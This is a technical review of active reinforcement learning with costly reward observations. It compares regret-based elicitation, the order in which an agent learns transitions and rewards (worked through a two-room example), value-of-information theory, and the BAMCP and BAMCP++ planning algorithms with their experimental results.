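An agent can also choose queries to learn the reward function as accurately as possible, but for a fixed number of queries this can produce a much worse policy.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, compared the two aims directly. Their program is given the transitions and an upper and lower bound on each reward. A person answers whether a reward is at least the midpoint of its interval, and each answer halves the interval. The program then picks the policy with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the largest amount by which another policy could outperform it under any rewards within the bounds.

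They tried two ways of choosing the question. The first asks about the pair with the widest interval. The second multiplies the width of each interval by the pair's occupancy, under either the current policy or the alternative policy that could beat it by the most, and asks about the pair with the largest product. On 20 random environments with 50 state-action pairs each, the first method shrank the total width of the intervals to 15.6% of its original value. The second left 67.8%, but it reduced regret faster. It found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions on average, and a provably optimal one in fewer than 100. Most pairs received no questions, while a few received as many as eight.

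They also tested a problem in which a program divides computing resources between two servers as demand changes. The problem had 900 state-action pairs, and learning the benefit of an allocation required an expensive simulation. The occupancy-weighted method brought regret almost to zero after 200 queries, and on average it queried only 12% of the pairs.

Regan and Boutilier weight by occupancy, though, rather than by the difference in occupancy between policies. In Late Fork, a program using their second method would readily query the rewards of the forced steps, because every policy visits them. This flaw probably mattered little in their random environments, where the program had five actions to choose from in every state.

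How often past behaviour visited a state is also a poor guide to whether its reward is worth observing when good policies would behave differently. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studied how to choose which states in a stored set of experience should get reward labels. In an environment of two rooms joined by a narrow passage, with half the states labelled, favouring the states that occurred most often in the data gave an average return of 0.2, while choosing states at random gave 0.7. The data contained few visits to the passage, but a policy needs good information about it to get from one room to the other. In other environments, favouring common states did better than choosing at random.

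Lindner and colleagues' method keeps a set of policies that might be optimal and finds the two whose difference in return is most uncertain. It then chooses the question that should reduce this uncertainty the most. They tested it on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, with a program instead of a human rating clips of the robots' behaviour. After 20 ratings, a swimming robot's regret was 2.4, compared with 13.3 for a method that chose questions to learn as much as possible about the rewards. For a four-legged robot, the figures were 2.2 and 17.2. The new method's questions were mainly about the parts of the corridor that its candidate policies used, and its model of the rewards was not necessarily more accurate overall.

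The gains were less consistent elsewhere. In a simple driving task, the new method did only slightly better than learning the rewards as a whole. On standard robot tasks it learned faster on average, but it did worse on a few than choosing questions at random. It also needed far more computing, about 40 hours per run in the corridor tests compared with two or three for the simpler methods. Much of that time went into recalculating the candidate policies. Calculating them only once gave a regret of 7.6 for the swimming robot, which was still lower than the simpler methods achieved.

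Lindner and colleagues caution that a reward model built for one environment may not be the best one for another. An agent uses occupancies to decide which questions to skip, and those occupancies depend on the environment's transitions. A clinic choosing only between "fast, then fast" and "fast, then slow" would have no reason to evaluate a check-up. If it later acquired a first-visit treatment that clears nine fevers in ten, more patients would reach the check-up, and its reward would start to matter.

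## When should an optimal agent learn the transitions before any reward?

Krueger and colleagues write that in some situations the optimal agent learns about the transitions P before it learns anything about the rewards R, so that it can choose its later queries more intelligently. They don't describe these situations or give a proof or example, and they leave experiments with unknown transitions to future work.

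A later experiment came closer to testing the claim. Schulze and Evans ran a planning program on a version of Late Fork with two forced steps, and in one condition the program did not know where any action led. It queried at the fork and not on the forced steps, as a Bayes-optimal agent would. But the program knew how many actions each state offered, so it could tell from the start which steps were forced and avoid querying their rewards without first learning the transitions.

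The claim is only that an optimal agent should sometimes learn the transitions before any reward, so one example proves it. It is harder to say when an agent should do this and why.

### Why waiting doesn't help in a bandit

An optimal bandit agent makes all its queries at the start, because it learns nothing from a step without a query and has less time left to use a later answer. As Krueger and colleagues point out, it should try an arm that looks worse than another only if it is going to query it. Otherwise, it gives up expected reward and learns nothing.

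Both conclusions fail when the agent doesn't know the transitions. The agent learns from seeing where an action leads even if it doesn't query the reward, and what it learns can make a later query worth more, although fewer steps remain. It may also have good reason to take an action that looks worse, without querying the reward, just to see which state comes next.

### Two rooms

An invented example shows how this can decide the order. In each of T episodes, an agent chooses action L or action R, which takes it to a room. L always leads to room X. R leads to room Y with probability p and to X otherwise. R's destination is the same in every episode, so the agent learns it by trying R once. The agent knows in advance that its first use of R will cost d.

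Each room's reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, is independent of the other rooms' rewards, and never changes. The agent receives the reward of the room it enters, but sees that reward only if it then pays c. Observations have no noise, so one per room is enough.

At the clinic, R might be a new treatment that may or may not leave patients in a different condition than the old treatment does. d would be the cost of training the staff to give the new treatment, and only the doctors could judge how good each condition is for the patient.

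An agent that never queries can stay with L and expect 1/2 per episode, for a total of T/2.

An agent that learns *rewards first* takes L and queries X. If X pays 1, no other room can be better, so the agent stays with L and collects T. If X pays 0, the agent pays d to try R. With probability p it finds Y, which brings 1/2 on average in each of the remaining T − 1 episodes. It doesn't need to query Y, because Y can't be worse than a room that pays nothing. The expected total is

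$$\frac{1}{2}\,T + \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{p\,(T-1)}{2} - d\right] - c \;=\; \frac{T}{2} + \frac{p\,(T-1)}{4} - c - \frac{d}{2}.$$

This assumes that R is worth trying after a bad answer, which is the case if p(T − 1)/2 is greater than d.

An agent that learns *transitions first* takes R straight away and pays d. If it finds itself in X, then both actions lead to the same room and no answer could change what it does. It never queries and expects T/2 from the rooms. If it finds itself in Y, it queries. When Y pays 1 it stays with R and collects T, and when Y pays 0 it switches to L and expects 1/2 in each of the remaining T − 1 episodes. The expected total is

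$$\frac{T}{2} - d + p\left[\frac{T-1}{4} - c\right].$$

Both plans gain p(T − 1)/4 from what the agent learns, so only their costs differ. With rewards first, the agent always pays c but pays d only half the time, when X turns out to be worthless. With transitions first, it always pays d but pays c only if Y exists as a separate choice. Transitions first saves (1 − p)c on queries and spends an extra d/2 on exploration. It is therefore the better of the two orders when

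$$d < 2\,(1-p)\,c.$$

Whether it also beats never querying is a separate matter, which requires p[(T − 1)/4 − c] to be greater than d.

With 21 episodes and p = 1/2, the expected totals are:

| Query cost c | Exploration cost d | Never query | Rewards first | Transitions first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 10.5 | 9.0 | **11.0** |
| 2 | 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 | **11.0** |
| 1 | 2 | 10.5 | **11.0** | 10.5 |

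The best of these three plans is optimal. Taking L without a query only delays everything else, and once the agent knows one room's reward, querying the other's doesn't help.

The case with c = 4 and d = 0 proves Krueger and colleagues' claim. At first, an answer about X is worth only 2.5, because half the time the agent has no second room to switch to. That is less than the price, so the agent shouldn't ask. If it tries R and arrives in Y, an answer is worth 5, so the agent should buy it. The value of a query has doubled without the agent seeing any rewards, which could not happen in a bandit.

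The claim doesn't always hold. When c = 1 and d = 2, the agent should ask about X before it tries R, because half the time the answer will save it the cost of 2.

### When the transitions are free

The case with d = 0 is an instance of a result about free information that I. J. Good published in 1967 in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. Good was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about betting on a horse. One bettor knows only that a champion jockey will ride it, while another knows that and much else. Each has correctly calculated the probability of a win from the evidence they have. Ayer asked why it is better to bet using the second bettor's probability.

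Good proved that someone who can make a free observation before choosing should expect to do at least as well as someone who chooses without it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its history. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson made a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931.

The proof is short. Suppose an observation has several possible results k, and the agent can choose among several plans j. Let g(k, j) be the probability of result k multiplied by the expected return of plan j given that result. An agent that observes first can choose the best plan for each result, while an agent that doesn't has to choose one plan for all of them. The first can always copy the second by ignoring what it saw, so

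$$\sum_k \max_j\, g(k,j) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k g(k,j).$$

The two sides are equal only if some plan is best whatever the result. Otherwise the observation has a positive value.

For the two rooms with c = 4 and d = 0, the observation is where R leads, and the plans are to query or not to query. Querying gains 5 − 4 = 1 if R leads to Y and loses 4 if R leads to X. An agent that has to decide without knowing where R leads would lose 1.5 on average by querying, so it doesn't query and gains nothing. An agent that knows can query only when R leads to Y, for an average gain of 0.5, which is the difference between 11.0 and 10.5 in the table.

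In this case, knowing where R leads helps the agent because it can then pay for an answer only when the answer is worth more than 4. The answer's average value is still 2.5, since it is worth 5 half the time and nothing the other half.

Good's theorem applies to exploration only if the agent can observe the transitions for free. Good stated the condition that the cost must be negligible. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, identifies two further assumptions. One is that making the observation doesn't change the situation the agent is asking about or the acts available to it afterwards. His example is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, so it can't be lit again when it is needed.

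An agent learns transitions by acting, so it can easily break this condition. In the two-room example it doesn't, because every episode starts in the same place with the same two actions. The episode the agent spends on R isn't wasted, since any untested room is worth 1/2 on average. An agent that had to go through a one-way door to find out what was behind it would be more like Costello.

The other assumption is that the agent will update its beliefs correctly after the observation and then choose the best act. Many learning programs don't. For example, Krueger and colleagues' simplest baseline applied the same query limit to every pair, so learning that a step was unavoidable would not have reduced the number of queries it made.

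Skyrms also shows that the theorem fails in *evidential decision theory*, which ranks acts by how good an outcome one would expect on learning that one had performed them. He uses a puzzle in which a fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expected the agent to take that box and leave a visible $1,000. An evidential agent would turn down a free look inside, because it expects that after looking it would take both the box and the $1,000, which would be a sign that the box is empty. This problem does not arise in the two-room example, because nobody has set the rewards or the transitions by predicting what the agent will do.

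If exploration has a cost, information about the transitions is still valuable, but getting it may cost the agent more than it is worth. Suppose c = 1 and d = 2, and the agent gets a free map that shows where R leads. If R leads to Y, the agent queries X and pays d only if X turns out to be worthless, for an expected total of 13.5. If R leads to X, it never queries and expects 10.5. The average is 12.0, which is 1.0 more than the best plan without the map. But an agent that gets the same information by trying R at the start expects only 10.5, which is worse than querying X first.

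### What moves the balance

The inequality d < 2(1 − p)c is specific to two rooms, but the comparison behind it applies more generally. Learning the transitions first saves the cost of queries that would have turned out irrelevant, while querying first saves the cost of exploration that a good answer would have made unnecessary. The agent should start with whichever saves more, if learning anything is worthwhile.

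Higher query costs favour learning the transitions first, because each irrelevant query wastes more money. With 21 episodes and p = 1/2, learning the rewards first can be the best plan only if a query costs less than about 1.67. Learning the transitions first can be the best plan at query costs of up to 5, if exploration is cheap enough.

Doubt about whether the agent has a real choice also favours learning transitions first, but only up to a point. Suppose c = 1 and d = 0.5, again with 21 episodes, and let p be the agent's probability that R leads to Y. At p = 0.9, rewards first gains 3.25 over never querying and transitions first gains 3.1. An irrelevant query is so unlikely that avoiding it isn't worth a guaranteed exploration cost. At p = 0.5, transitions first gains 1.5 and rewards first only 1.25. At p = 0.1, both plans do worse than never querying, because R is too unlikely to offer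 anything new to justify spending anything to find out.

An agent that already knows the dynamics has even less reason to explore first. It can use occupancies, as in the clinic example, to calculate which rewards affect the difference in value between policies, and query those rewards when it first reaches them.

The cost d has to include risk. For an agent that maximises expected return, a 5% chance of losing 20 counts as an exploration cost of 1. With c = 2 and p = 1/2, the agent should still learn the transitions first at that risk, but it should query first if the chance of the loss is more than 10%.

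Learning rewards first is more attractive when the agent expects its first query to reveal a high reward. Suppose the agent believes that X pays 1 with probability 0.9, while Y is still equally likely to pay 0 or 1. Keep c = 2 and p = 1/2, and use 201 episodes so that learning is worthwhile even though X is probably fine. An agent that queries X first pays for exploration only one time in ten. An agent that tries R first always pays for it, and also gives up some reward if it lands in Y. Learning transitions first is therefore better only if d is less than about 0.89, compared with 2 when X was as uncertain as Y.

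Increasing the number of episodes, T, makes learning more likely to be worthwhile. With noiseless rewards, both plans gain the same amount from the extra episodes, so T doesn't favour either order and does not appear in the condition d < 2(1 − p)c.

When rewards are noisy, a longer horizon usually favours learning the transitions first. An agent with more episodes ahead has reason to estimate each reward more precisely, so it buys more answers about every room that matters. In the earlier example with noisy answers at 10 each, an agent with 4,096 episodes should plan to buy eight, for a total of 80, and an agent with 16,384 episodes should plan to buy 17, for a total of 170. That money is wasted if the choice the answers were meant to inform turns out not to exist. The loss from trying an action once to see where it leads doesn't grow in this way.

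This last argument is weaker when the transitions are random. Trying an action once no longer settles where it leads, and an agent with a longer horizon may want to know the probabilities more precisely as well as the rewards. It would then explore more and also spend more on queries, so the horizon alone doesn't determine which to learn first.

### Information that helps other information

Economists call two pieces of information *complements* if having one makes the other more valuable, like the two halves of a torn map. They call them *substitutes* if having one makes the other less valuable, like two copies of the same map.

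In *When are signals complements or substitutes?* (2013), Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer call two signals complements only if each makes the other more valuable in every decision problem, and substitutes only if each makes the other less valuable in every decision problem. Under this definition, whether signals are complements depends only on the signals themselves, whatever the agent wants to do with them.

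Many pairs of signals are neither always substitutes nor always complements. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) gives an example in which each of two signals has two parts. The first part of each signal reveals the same fact, so having both first parts is no better than having one. The second parts reveal another fact only when combined. The signals are substitutes if the decision depends mainly on the first fact, and complements if it depends mainly on the second.

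Transitions and rewards can switch in the same way. Consider two pieces of information in the two-room example: a map that shows where R leads, and the reward of X. Suppose the agent can have either or both for free and then has 20 episodes, with p = 1/2, d = 2 and no further queries. Compare the original problem with one in which each visit to Y also brings a known bonus of 0.3. The information increases the expected total by these amounts:

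| Information | No bonus in Y | Bonus of 0.3 in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | 0 | 1.0 |
| Reward of X only | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Both | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Without the bonus, the map and the reward of X are complements. The map alone is worth nothing, because the agent would stay with L whatever the map showed, but it is worth 0.5 once the agent knows the reward of X. If that reward is zero, the agent wants to try R, and the map can save it from paying 2 for a route back to the same room.

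With the bonus, an agent with no information already prefers to try R. The map alone is now worth 1.0, because half the time it saves the agent a loss of 2. But if the agent knows the reward of X, half the time that reward is 1 and the agent stays with L anyway. The map is useful only in the other half of cases, so its value falls to 0.5. The map and the reward are now substitutes, even though neither the signals nor the agent's beliefs have changed.

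Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, explain when this kind of change can happen. They fix one decision problem with a finite number of acts and ask how seeing one signal affects the average value of another. The effect is the difference between two nonnegative quantities. One measures how far the first signal moves the agent's beliefs to where the second is more useful, and the other measures how far the first signal settles the decision by itself.

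If no result of the first signal would change the agent's choice, the second quantity is zero, so the first signal can't make the other signal less valuable on average. The researchers have checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument.

The two-room table fits this result. Without the bonus, the map alone never changes the agent's choice, so it can't make learning the reward of X less valuable. With the bonus, the map alone changes the choice if it shows that R leads to X, so learning the map and learning the reward of X can be substitutes.

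A signal that can change the agent's choice can still make another signal more valuable. Shah and colleagues give a numerical example with three possible states of the world, three acts and two signals. With one starting belief, seeing a signal that is useless alone raises the value of the other from about 0.068 to 0.085. The first signal's more common result makes one state much less likely, leaving the agent unsure mainly between the two states that the other signal tells apart. With another starting belief, either signal alone could change the choice, and seeing one more than doubles the value of the other because they help the agent choose between different pairs of acts. With a third, each signal is worth 2.5 alone, but seeing one cuts the other's value to about 0.09 because both help with the same choice.

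For an agent in active reinforcement learning, this suggests that learning about transitions is most likely to increase the value of queries when the transitions alone don't determine which action is best. For example, if an agent has identical beliefs about all its rewards, seeing where its actions lead doesn't make it prefer one of them, but it does show which rewards could. If an agent already has strong beliefs about its rewards, a transition may be enough to determine its choice. Once it learns that a promising room is unreachable, for instance, it has no use for querying the reward there.

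However, an agent can't decide which of two pieces of information to get first just by knowing that they are complements. Shah and colleagues point out that the interaction they measure doesn't depend on what either signal costs. In the original two-room problem, both orders gained the same amount from information, so the cheaper order was better.

### Why the best order is often mixed

Either plan can involve learning both rewards and transitions. An agent that starts with rewards will explore if its first answer is bad, and an agent that starts with transitions will query if it finds a second room. In a larger environment, the agent must choose again between learning rewards and learning transitions after each thing it learns, with new beliefs and costs that vary from place to place. Learning transitions first is probably not the better choice every time.

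Suppose the agent has a third action, S, which leads to a new room Z with probability 1/2 and otherwise to X. As before, the reward in Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1. R is free to try, the first use of S costs 2, a query costs 1, and there are 21 episodes.

The best plan is to start with R. If R leads to X, the agent is in the same position as in the last row of the first table, with S in place of R. It should query X, and pay to try S only if X pays nothing. In this case it learns a transition, then a reward, and possibly then another transition. If R leads to Y, the agent should query Y. If Y pays nothing, it should go to X and query there, and try S only if X pays nothing either.

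This plan has an expected total of about 12.84. Querying X before trying R yields about 12.78, and paying to try S before making any query yields at most about 11.9. The two best plans differ little because an answer about X would now be useless only if both R and S led back to X, which has a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/2.

The comparison therefore applies to one transition at a time. An agent can have good reason to learn where its cheap actions lead before it pays to observe any reward, then to pay for a reward observation before it tries an expensive action.

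## Can an algorithm work out the right order by itself?

In the two-room example, comparing a few plans by hand was enough to find the best order. A larger environment has far too many plans to list, because the agent chooses again each time it learns something. Schulze and Evans showed that a program can treat the problem as ordinary planning if it includes the agent's beliefs in the state.

### Adding beliefs to the state

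A *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process* has states of the form (s, b), where s is the agent's situation and b is its current beliefs. The agent knows the rules of this enlarged environment even though it doesn't know those of the original, because it can use its beliefs to calculate how probable each next observation is and Bayes' rule to work out what it would believe afterwards. An optimal plan for the enlarged problem is therefore Bayes-optimal in the original one.

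In this scheme, an agent needs no special instruction to explore. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent racing on a track without knowing how slippery it is. A Bayes-optimal agent drives and brakes a few times to find out, even though this slows its first lap, because what it learns will make later laps faster.

Schulze and Evans fit active reinforcement learning into this scheme by treating each pair (i, a) as an action in its own right, so that every action a has a queried form (1, a) and an unqueried form (0, a). An unqueried reward still appears as a blank. The best expected total with n steps left is then

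$$V_n(s,b)=\max_{i,a}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_b[r(s,a)]-i\,c+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{n-1}(s',b')\big]\Big\}.$$

The new belief b′ always includes information about the next state s′, but includes information about the reward only if i = 1. An action brings the same reward and leads to the same next state whether or not the agent queries, so querying changes the action's value by the amount that seeing the reward improves later choices, minus c. The equation therefore implies that the agent should query when the value of information exceeds the price, and this rule doesn't need to be added separately.

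The order follows too. Take the two rooms again, with 21 episodes, c = 4 and free exploration. These are the expected totals for querying or not querying in the first episode, if the agent acts optimally from then on:

| Situation in the first episode | Query now | Don't query now |
|---|---|---|
| In X after taking L, with R untried | 9.0 | 10.875 |
| In X after taking R | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| In Y after taking R | 11.5 | 11.25 |

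An agent that starts with L can expect at most 10.875. An agent that starts with R can expect 11.0, the average of 10.5 and 11.5. The program therefore picks R, and queries only if R leads to Y. By choosing the option with the highest expected value at each step, it learns about a transition before deciding whether to query a reward.

The difficulty is the number of belief states. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a small problem in which the number of reachable states is 4 to the power of the number of steps, which is over a million after ten steps. Queries make the number grow faster. With five states, three actions and rewards of 0 or 1, each step has 45 possibilities (3 actions × 5 next states × 3 reward results, which are 0, 1 or no observed reward). Ten steps allow about 3 × 10¹⁶ histories. Many of these lead to the same beliefs, but merging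 them still leaves the problem too large to solve.

According to *Learning is planning* (2012), it is intractable even to guarantee that every action is within a small margin of the best one. In many situations, a program can efficiently achieve a weaker guarantee, which allows worse actions on a limited number of steps. The weaker guarantee is less reassuring here because those steps could well be the early ones, when the order of learning matters.

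In an ordinary bandit problem, a program can compute a number called the Gittins index for each arm separately, then pick the arm with the highest index. Krueger and colleagues point out that no such index can be optimal when rewards cost money to observe, because the choice between two arms can depend on the value of a third.

### Why standard methods never query

Most practical learning algorithms explore using simpler rules rather than planning over beliefs. These rules work well when observing rewards is free, but Schulze and Evans explain why three of the most common would never pay to observe a reward, or would learn not to.

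Under *optimism*, the agent adds a bonus to every reward it is unsure of and then plans as if the inflated rewards were real. It treats every reward as known, so a query would cost c and reveal nothing, and the best plan under these rewards contains no queries.

*Thompson sampling*, also called posterior sampling, fails for the same reason. The agent samples a possible world from its beliefs and follows the best plan for that world. Because the sampled world's rewards are already specified, the plan never includes paying to observe them.

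Both kinds of agent would still see where their actions lead, so their beliefs about transitions would improve while their beliefs about rewards stayed at the prior. In a sense, they would learn transitions first but never learn the rewards. Krueger and colleagues avoided this by giving their posterior-sampling agents a separate rule for queries.

*Temporal-difference learning* doesn't use a model of the world. It keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state, and after each step it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state. If Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking a and then acting optimally with full knowledge, the two forms of an action satisfy

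$$Q^*(s,(1,a)) = Q^*(s,(0,a)) - c.$$

The learner therefore learns that querying is always worse by c. It will still query sometimes when it acts at random, but the number of queries depends on how often it acts at random, not on how much the answers are worth.

The equation for temporal-difference learning uses only the state s, while the Bayes-adaptive equation also includes the agent's beliefs b. Without b, it can't account for how an answer improves the agent's later choices. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) shows how much this can matter even when rewards are free to observe. In its example, an agent searches a binary tree for the one leaf that carries a reward, and can return to the root after each failure. A policy that depends on the agent's beliefs can rule out leaves one by one until it finds the reward. The best policy that depends only on the current position has an expected return of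 $1/2^{k}$ for a tree of depth k, which is less than one in a thousand when k = 10.

Treating reward monitoring as a separate part of the environment doesn't help by itself. Parisi and colleagues warn that an agent that starts avoiding monitoring costs too early will never see the rewards it needs to learn from.

### Tree search over beliefs

A program can't examine every belief state, but it may not need to. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, introduced an algorithm that explores only the more promising ones. They call it BAMCP, for Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning. Before each real action, it builds a tree of possible futures in which each node stands for a history of actions and observations. Then it repeats these steps many times:

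1. Draw one complete world from the agent's current beliefs.
2. Start at the root of the tree and move down it. At each node n, choose the action with the largest value of $Q(n,a) + u\sqrt{\log N(n)/N(n,a)}$, and let the drawn world determine what happens next. Here Q(n, a) is the average return of earlier simulations that took a at that node, N counts visits, and u is a constant.
3. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add a node for it.
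4. Play out the remaining steps with a fast, simple policy. This is the *rollout*.
5. Use the total return to update the averages at every node along the path.

When the time for planning runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root.

The square root in step 2 is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried. With u = 3, if the search has tried one action 100 times and another 10 times, the first gets a bonus of about 0.65 and the second gets about 2.06. This is also a form of optimism, but it applies to simulations, which use only computing time. The agent doesn't act as if the world were better than it expects.

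Step 1 saves most of the work because the program never has to apply Bayes' rule inside the tree. Suppose R leads to Y in half the drawn worlds. Only simulations using those worlds can reach the node "took R, arrived in Y", so the simulations that reach it already represent the right beliefs there. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this works because the choice of action at a node doesn't depend on which world the program drew. If the simulated agent could see the drawn rewards, it would have no need to query them.

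Guez and colleagues also had the program sample only the parts of a world that a simulation visits. They proved that, as the number of simulations grows, the estimates at the root converge to within any chosen precision of the Bayes-optimal values. In a standard maze test, BAMCP collected a total reward of 965, while the best competing method they ran under the same time limit collected 671.

In those tests the agent was uncertain only about transitions. Schulze and Evans adapted the method to active reinforcement learning by making the agent uncertain about rewards as well and letting simulated agents query them. A simulated query subtracts the query cost c from the return, and the tree branches on the observed reward. If the agent doesn't query, the reward still counts toward the return, but the tree branches only on the next state. The convergence result still holds, so with enough simulations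 the program would find the right order of learning in any environment of this kind.

### The vicious circle and how BAMCP++ breaks it

With a realistic number of simulations, BAMCP hardly queried. Schulze and Evans attribute this to the rollout policy, which is trained by temporal-difference learning only on the agent's real experience. Before any real queries, this policy is essentially random, so a simulated query doesn't improve the simulated choices that follow it, and BAMCP calculates that querying isn't worthwhile. The agent then doesn't query, so the rollout policy has no rewards to learn from and stays random.

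Their bandit test shows roughly how large the error is. Under a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, one answer moves a treatment's expected success rate from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25. An agent that uses the answer well expects 0.625 per later patient instead of 0.5. Over the 29 remaining patients, the answer is worth about 3.6, and it costs 0.5. But if the rollout picks treatments at random, the simulated agent earns 0.5 per patient whatever the answer was, so the query appears to lose exactly 0.5.

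BAMCP++, Schulze and Evans's improved version, changes two things. The first is *delayed tree expansion*, which means running several rollouts from a new node before the search starts choosing among the actions there. A single simulated return is very noisy. In the bandit with 29 patients left, returns from random play have a standard deviation of about 7.6, which can easily hide a gain of 3. Averaging several returns makes the search less likely to abandon queries after a few unlucky simulations.

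The second change, *episodic rollouts*, removes the circularity. Each simulation gets its own copy of the temporal-difference learner, which also learns from the answers the simulated agent buys. If a simulated query reveals a success, the copy raises its estimate for that treatment and chooses it more often in the rest of the simulation. The query then leads to a higher simulated return even if the real agent has never bought an answer. This change makes each simulation take longer.

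However, the simulated agent can query only inside the search tree, not during rollouts. A plan to learn the transitions now and query later therefore gets credit for the query only if the tree reaches that far. This matters little in the two rooms, where the query comes right after the first move. If an agent had to explore for dozens of steps before it knew what to ask, BAMCP++ would probably undervalue the exploration unless it ran very many simulations.

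### Two simpler rules for querying

Schulze and Evans compared BAMCP++ with two rules that a programmer can add to an ordinary temporal-difference learner. *First-N*, like Krueger and colleagues' simplest baseline, queries the reward for each state-action pair only on the first N visits. It therefore pays to observe rewards when the agent knows least about where its actions lead.

The *mind-changing cost heuristic* comes from Krueger and colleagues, who designed it for bandits. It estimates how many queries in a row, m, it would take to bring the second-best arm level with the best one. Then it estimates how much the agent should expect to lose by committing to its current favourite for good. The agent keeps querying while

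$$c\,m < \alpha \times \text{expected loss},$$

where α is a constant that the programmer chooses. Because m is a number of queries and not just one, the rule avoids the mistake of judging a query by what a single answer could change. In bandit tests with 10,000 steps and query costs of 2 and 50, it never quite beat the best of the other methods, but its performance held up better when the query cost changed.

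For environments with several states, Schulze and Evans replaced the expected loss with a generous upper bound. The agent queries while

$$c\,\mu < E\,(Q_{\max} - \bar V),$$

where E is the number of episodes left, $Q_{\max}$ is the most that any policy could still turn out to earn per episode, and $\bar V$ is the value of the best policy found so far. The constant μ takes the place of m, which is hard to estimate. For example, if c = 0.5, μ = 20, the maximum is 1 and the best known policy earns 0.8, the agent queries until 50 episodes remain. The inequality contains nothing about the particular state the agent is in, so the agent pays for forced steps as readily as for real choices.

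### Results on small problems

The bandit test used success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, a query cost of 0.5 and up to 40 trials. The programs ran 200,000 simulations, and Schulze and Evans averaged the results over 100 repeats. In 30 trials, an agent that knew the better treatment would expect 24 successes, or a return of 22.5 after paying for three queries. Random choice would yield 15. BAMCP++ mostly came close to the return of an agent that knew the better treatment and paid for three queries, while BAMCP was closer to random choice. With 30 trials, a Bayes-optimal agent is certain to query at the first few steps, but BAMCP almost never did.

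BAMCP++ also queried too little when there were few trials, and was near-optimal only with more than 15. With 15 trials, it still wrongly estimated that not querying was better, even after 100,000 simulations. With 12 trials, a first answer is worth up to 11/8, or about 1.4, but only if the agent uses it well on every later trial. If the simulated agent used it on a third of the later trials and chose at random on the others, it would gain less than 0.5, and the query would appear to be a waste.

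The same weakness appears when the agent knows the rewards but not the transitions. Schulze and Evans tested this case by running the original BAMCP on Double-Loop, an ordinary problem in which the agent must choose between two loops of states. With 10,000 simulations, BAMCP did very well on loops of length 4, but its performance dropped quickly on longer loops, until it was no better than a simple temporal-difference learner. Going all the way round an unfamiliar loop is worthwhile only if the agent then uses what it has learned many times, and few simulations included that repeated use.

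Schulze and Evans also used BAMCP++ for planning in the test on Late Fork with two forced steps. They ran it both with known and with unknown transitions, and it came close to the best possible return when there were more than 17 episodes.

The last tests used 25 random environments with five states and three actions each, and several versions of the Forks. Schulze and Evans gave BAMCP++ the same prior that had generated the random environments. They tuned First-N and BAMCP++ once, on random environments, but had to tune the mind-changing rule separately for every kind of environment because it did so badly otherwise. These are some of the average returns, net of query costs:

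| Environment | BAMCP++ | First-N | Mind-changing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random environments | **60.2** | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late Fork (5), 30 episodes | **27.4** | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Late Fork (5), 50 episodes | 43.5 | **45.2** | 42.1 |
| Early Fork (5), 30 episodes | **23.8** | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Early Fork (5), 50 episodes | 32.9 | **42.9** | 39.3 |

BAMCP++ got higher returns than First-N on the random environments without making more queries, which suggests that it chose its queries better. The size of its lead is uncertain because the returns had standard deviations of 8.8 for BAMCP++ and 16 for First-N, and because BAMCP++'s prior was exactly right for this test.

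On the Forks, First-N overtook BAMCP++ as the number of episodes grew. In the ten-state Early Fork, both methods earned about 79% of the maximum over 30 episodes. Over 50 episodes, First-N rose to 86% and BAMCP++ fell to 66%. A Bayes-optimal agent would not do this badly with more episodes. The longer task had 250 steps, so BAMCP++ had to search a much larger tree with the same number of simulations per step. First-N pays to observe irrelevant rewards, but only on the first N visits to each state-action pair, and its earnings in the remaining episodes make up for the cost.

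The tests also favored First-N. All rewards were 0 or 1, so no pair was much noisier than another, and actions rarely had nearly equal values. A single value of N therefore suited every pair. Schulze and Evans note that if some rewards were far noisier than others, an optimal agent would have to query them many more times.

None of these results shows an agent choosing to learn transitions first. Late Fork could not show this, because the agent knew from the start which steps were forced. The random environments were a better test, because every state offered three actions and the agent did not know where any of them led. But for those environments, Schulze and Evans report only how much the agents earned and how often they queried, not when they queried or what they knew about transitions at the time.

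A suitable test would hide from the agent whether it has a real choice, as the two-room problem does. That problem is small enough to solve exactly, and the best order changes when the exploration cost passes 2(1 − p)c. An experimenter could vary the two costs and check whether a program changes its order at that point.

### Agents that learn to plan

Tree search repeats its simulations before every action. *Meta-learning* does most of its computation in advance, by training a neural network on many related tasks so that it learns how to explore a new one. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents this as a way to approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour when exact planning over beliefs is intractable. In principle, a network trained on tasks where observing rewards costs money could learn to explore the transitions before paying to observe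 rewards.

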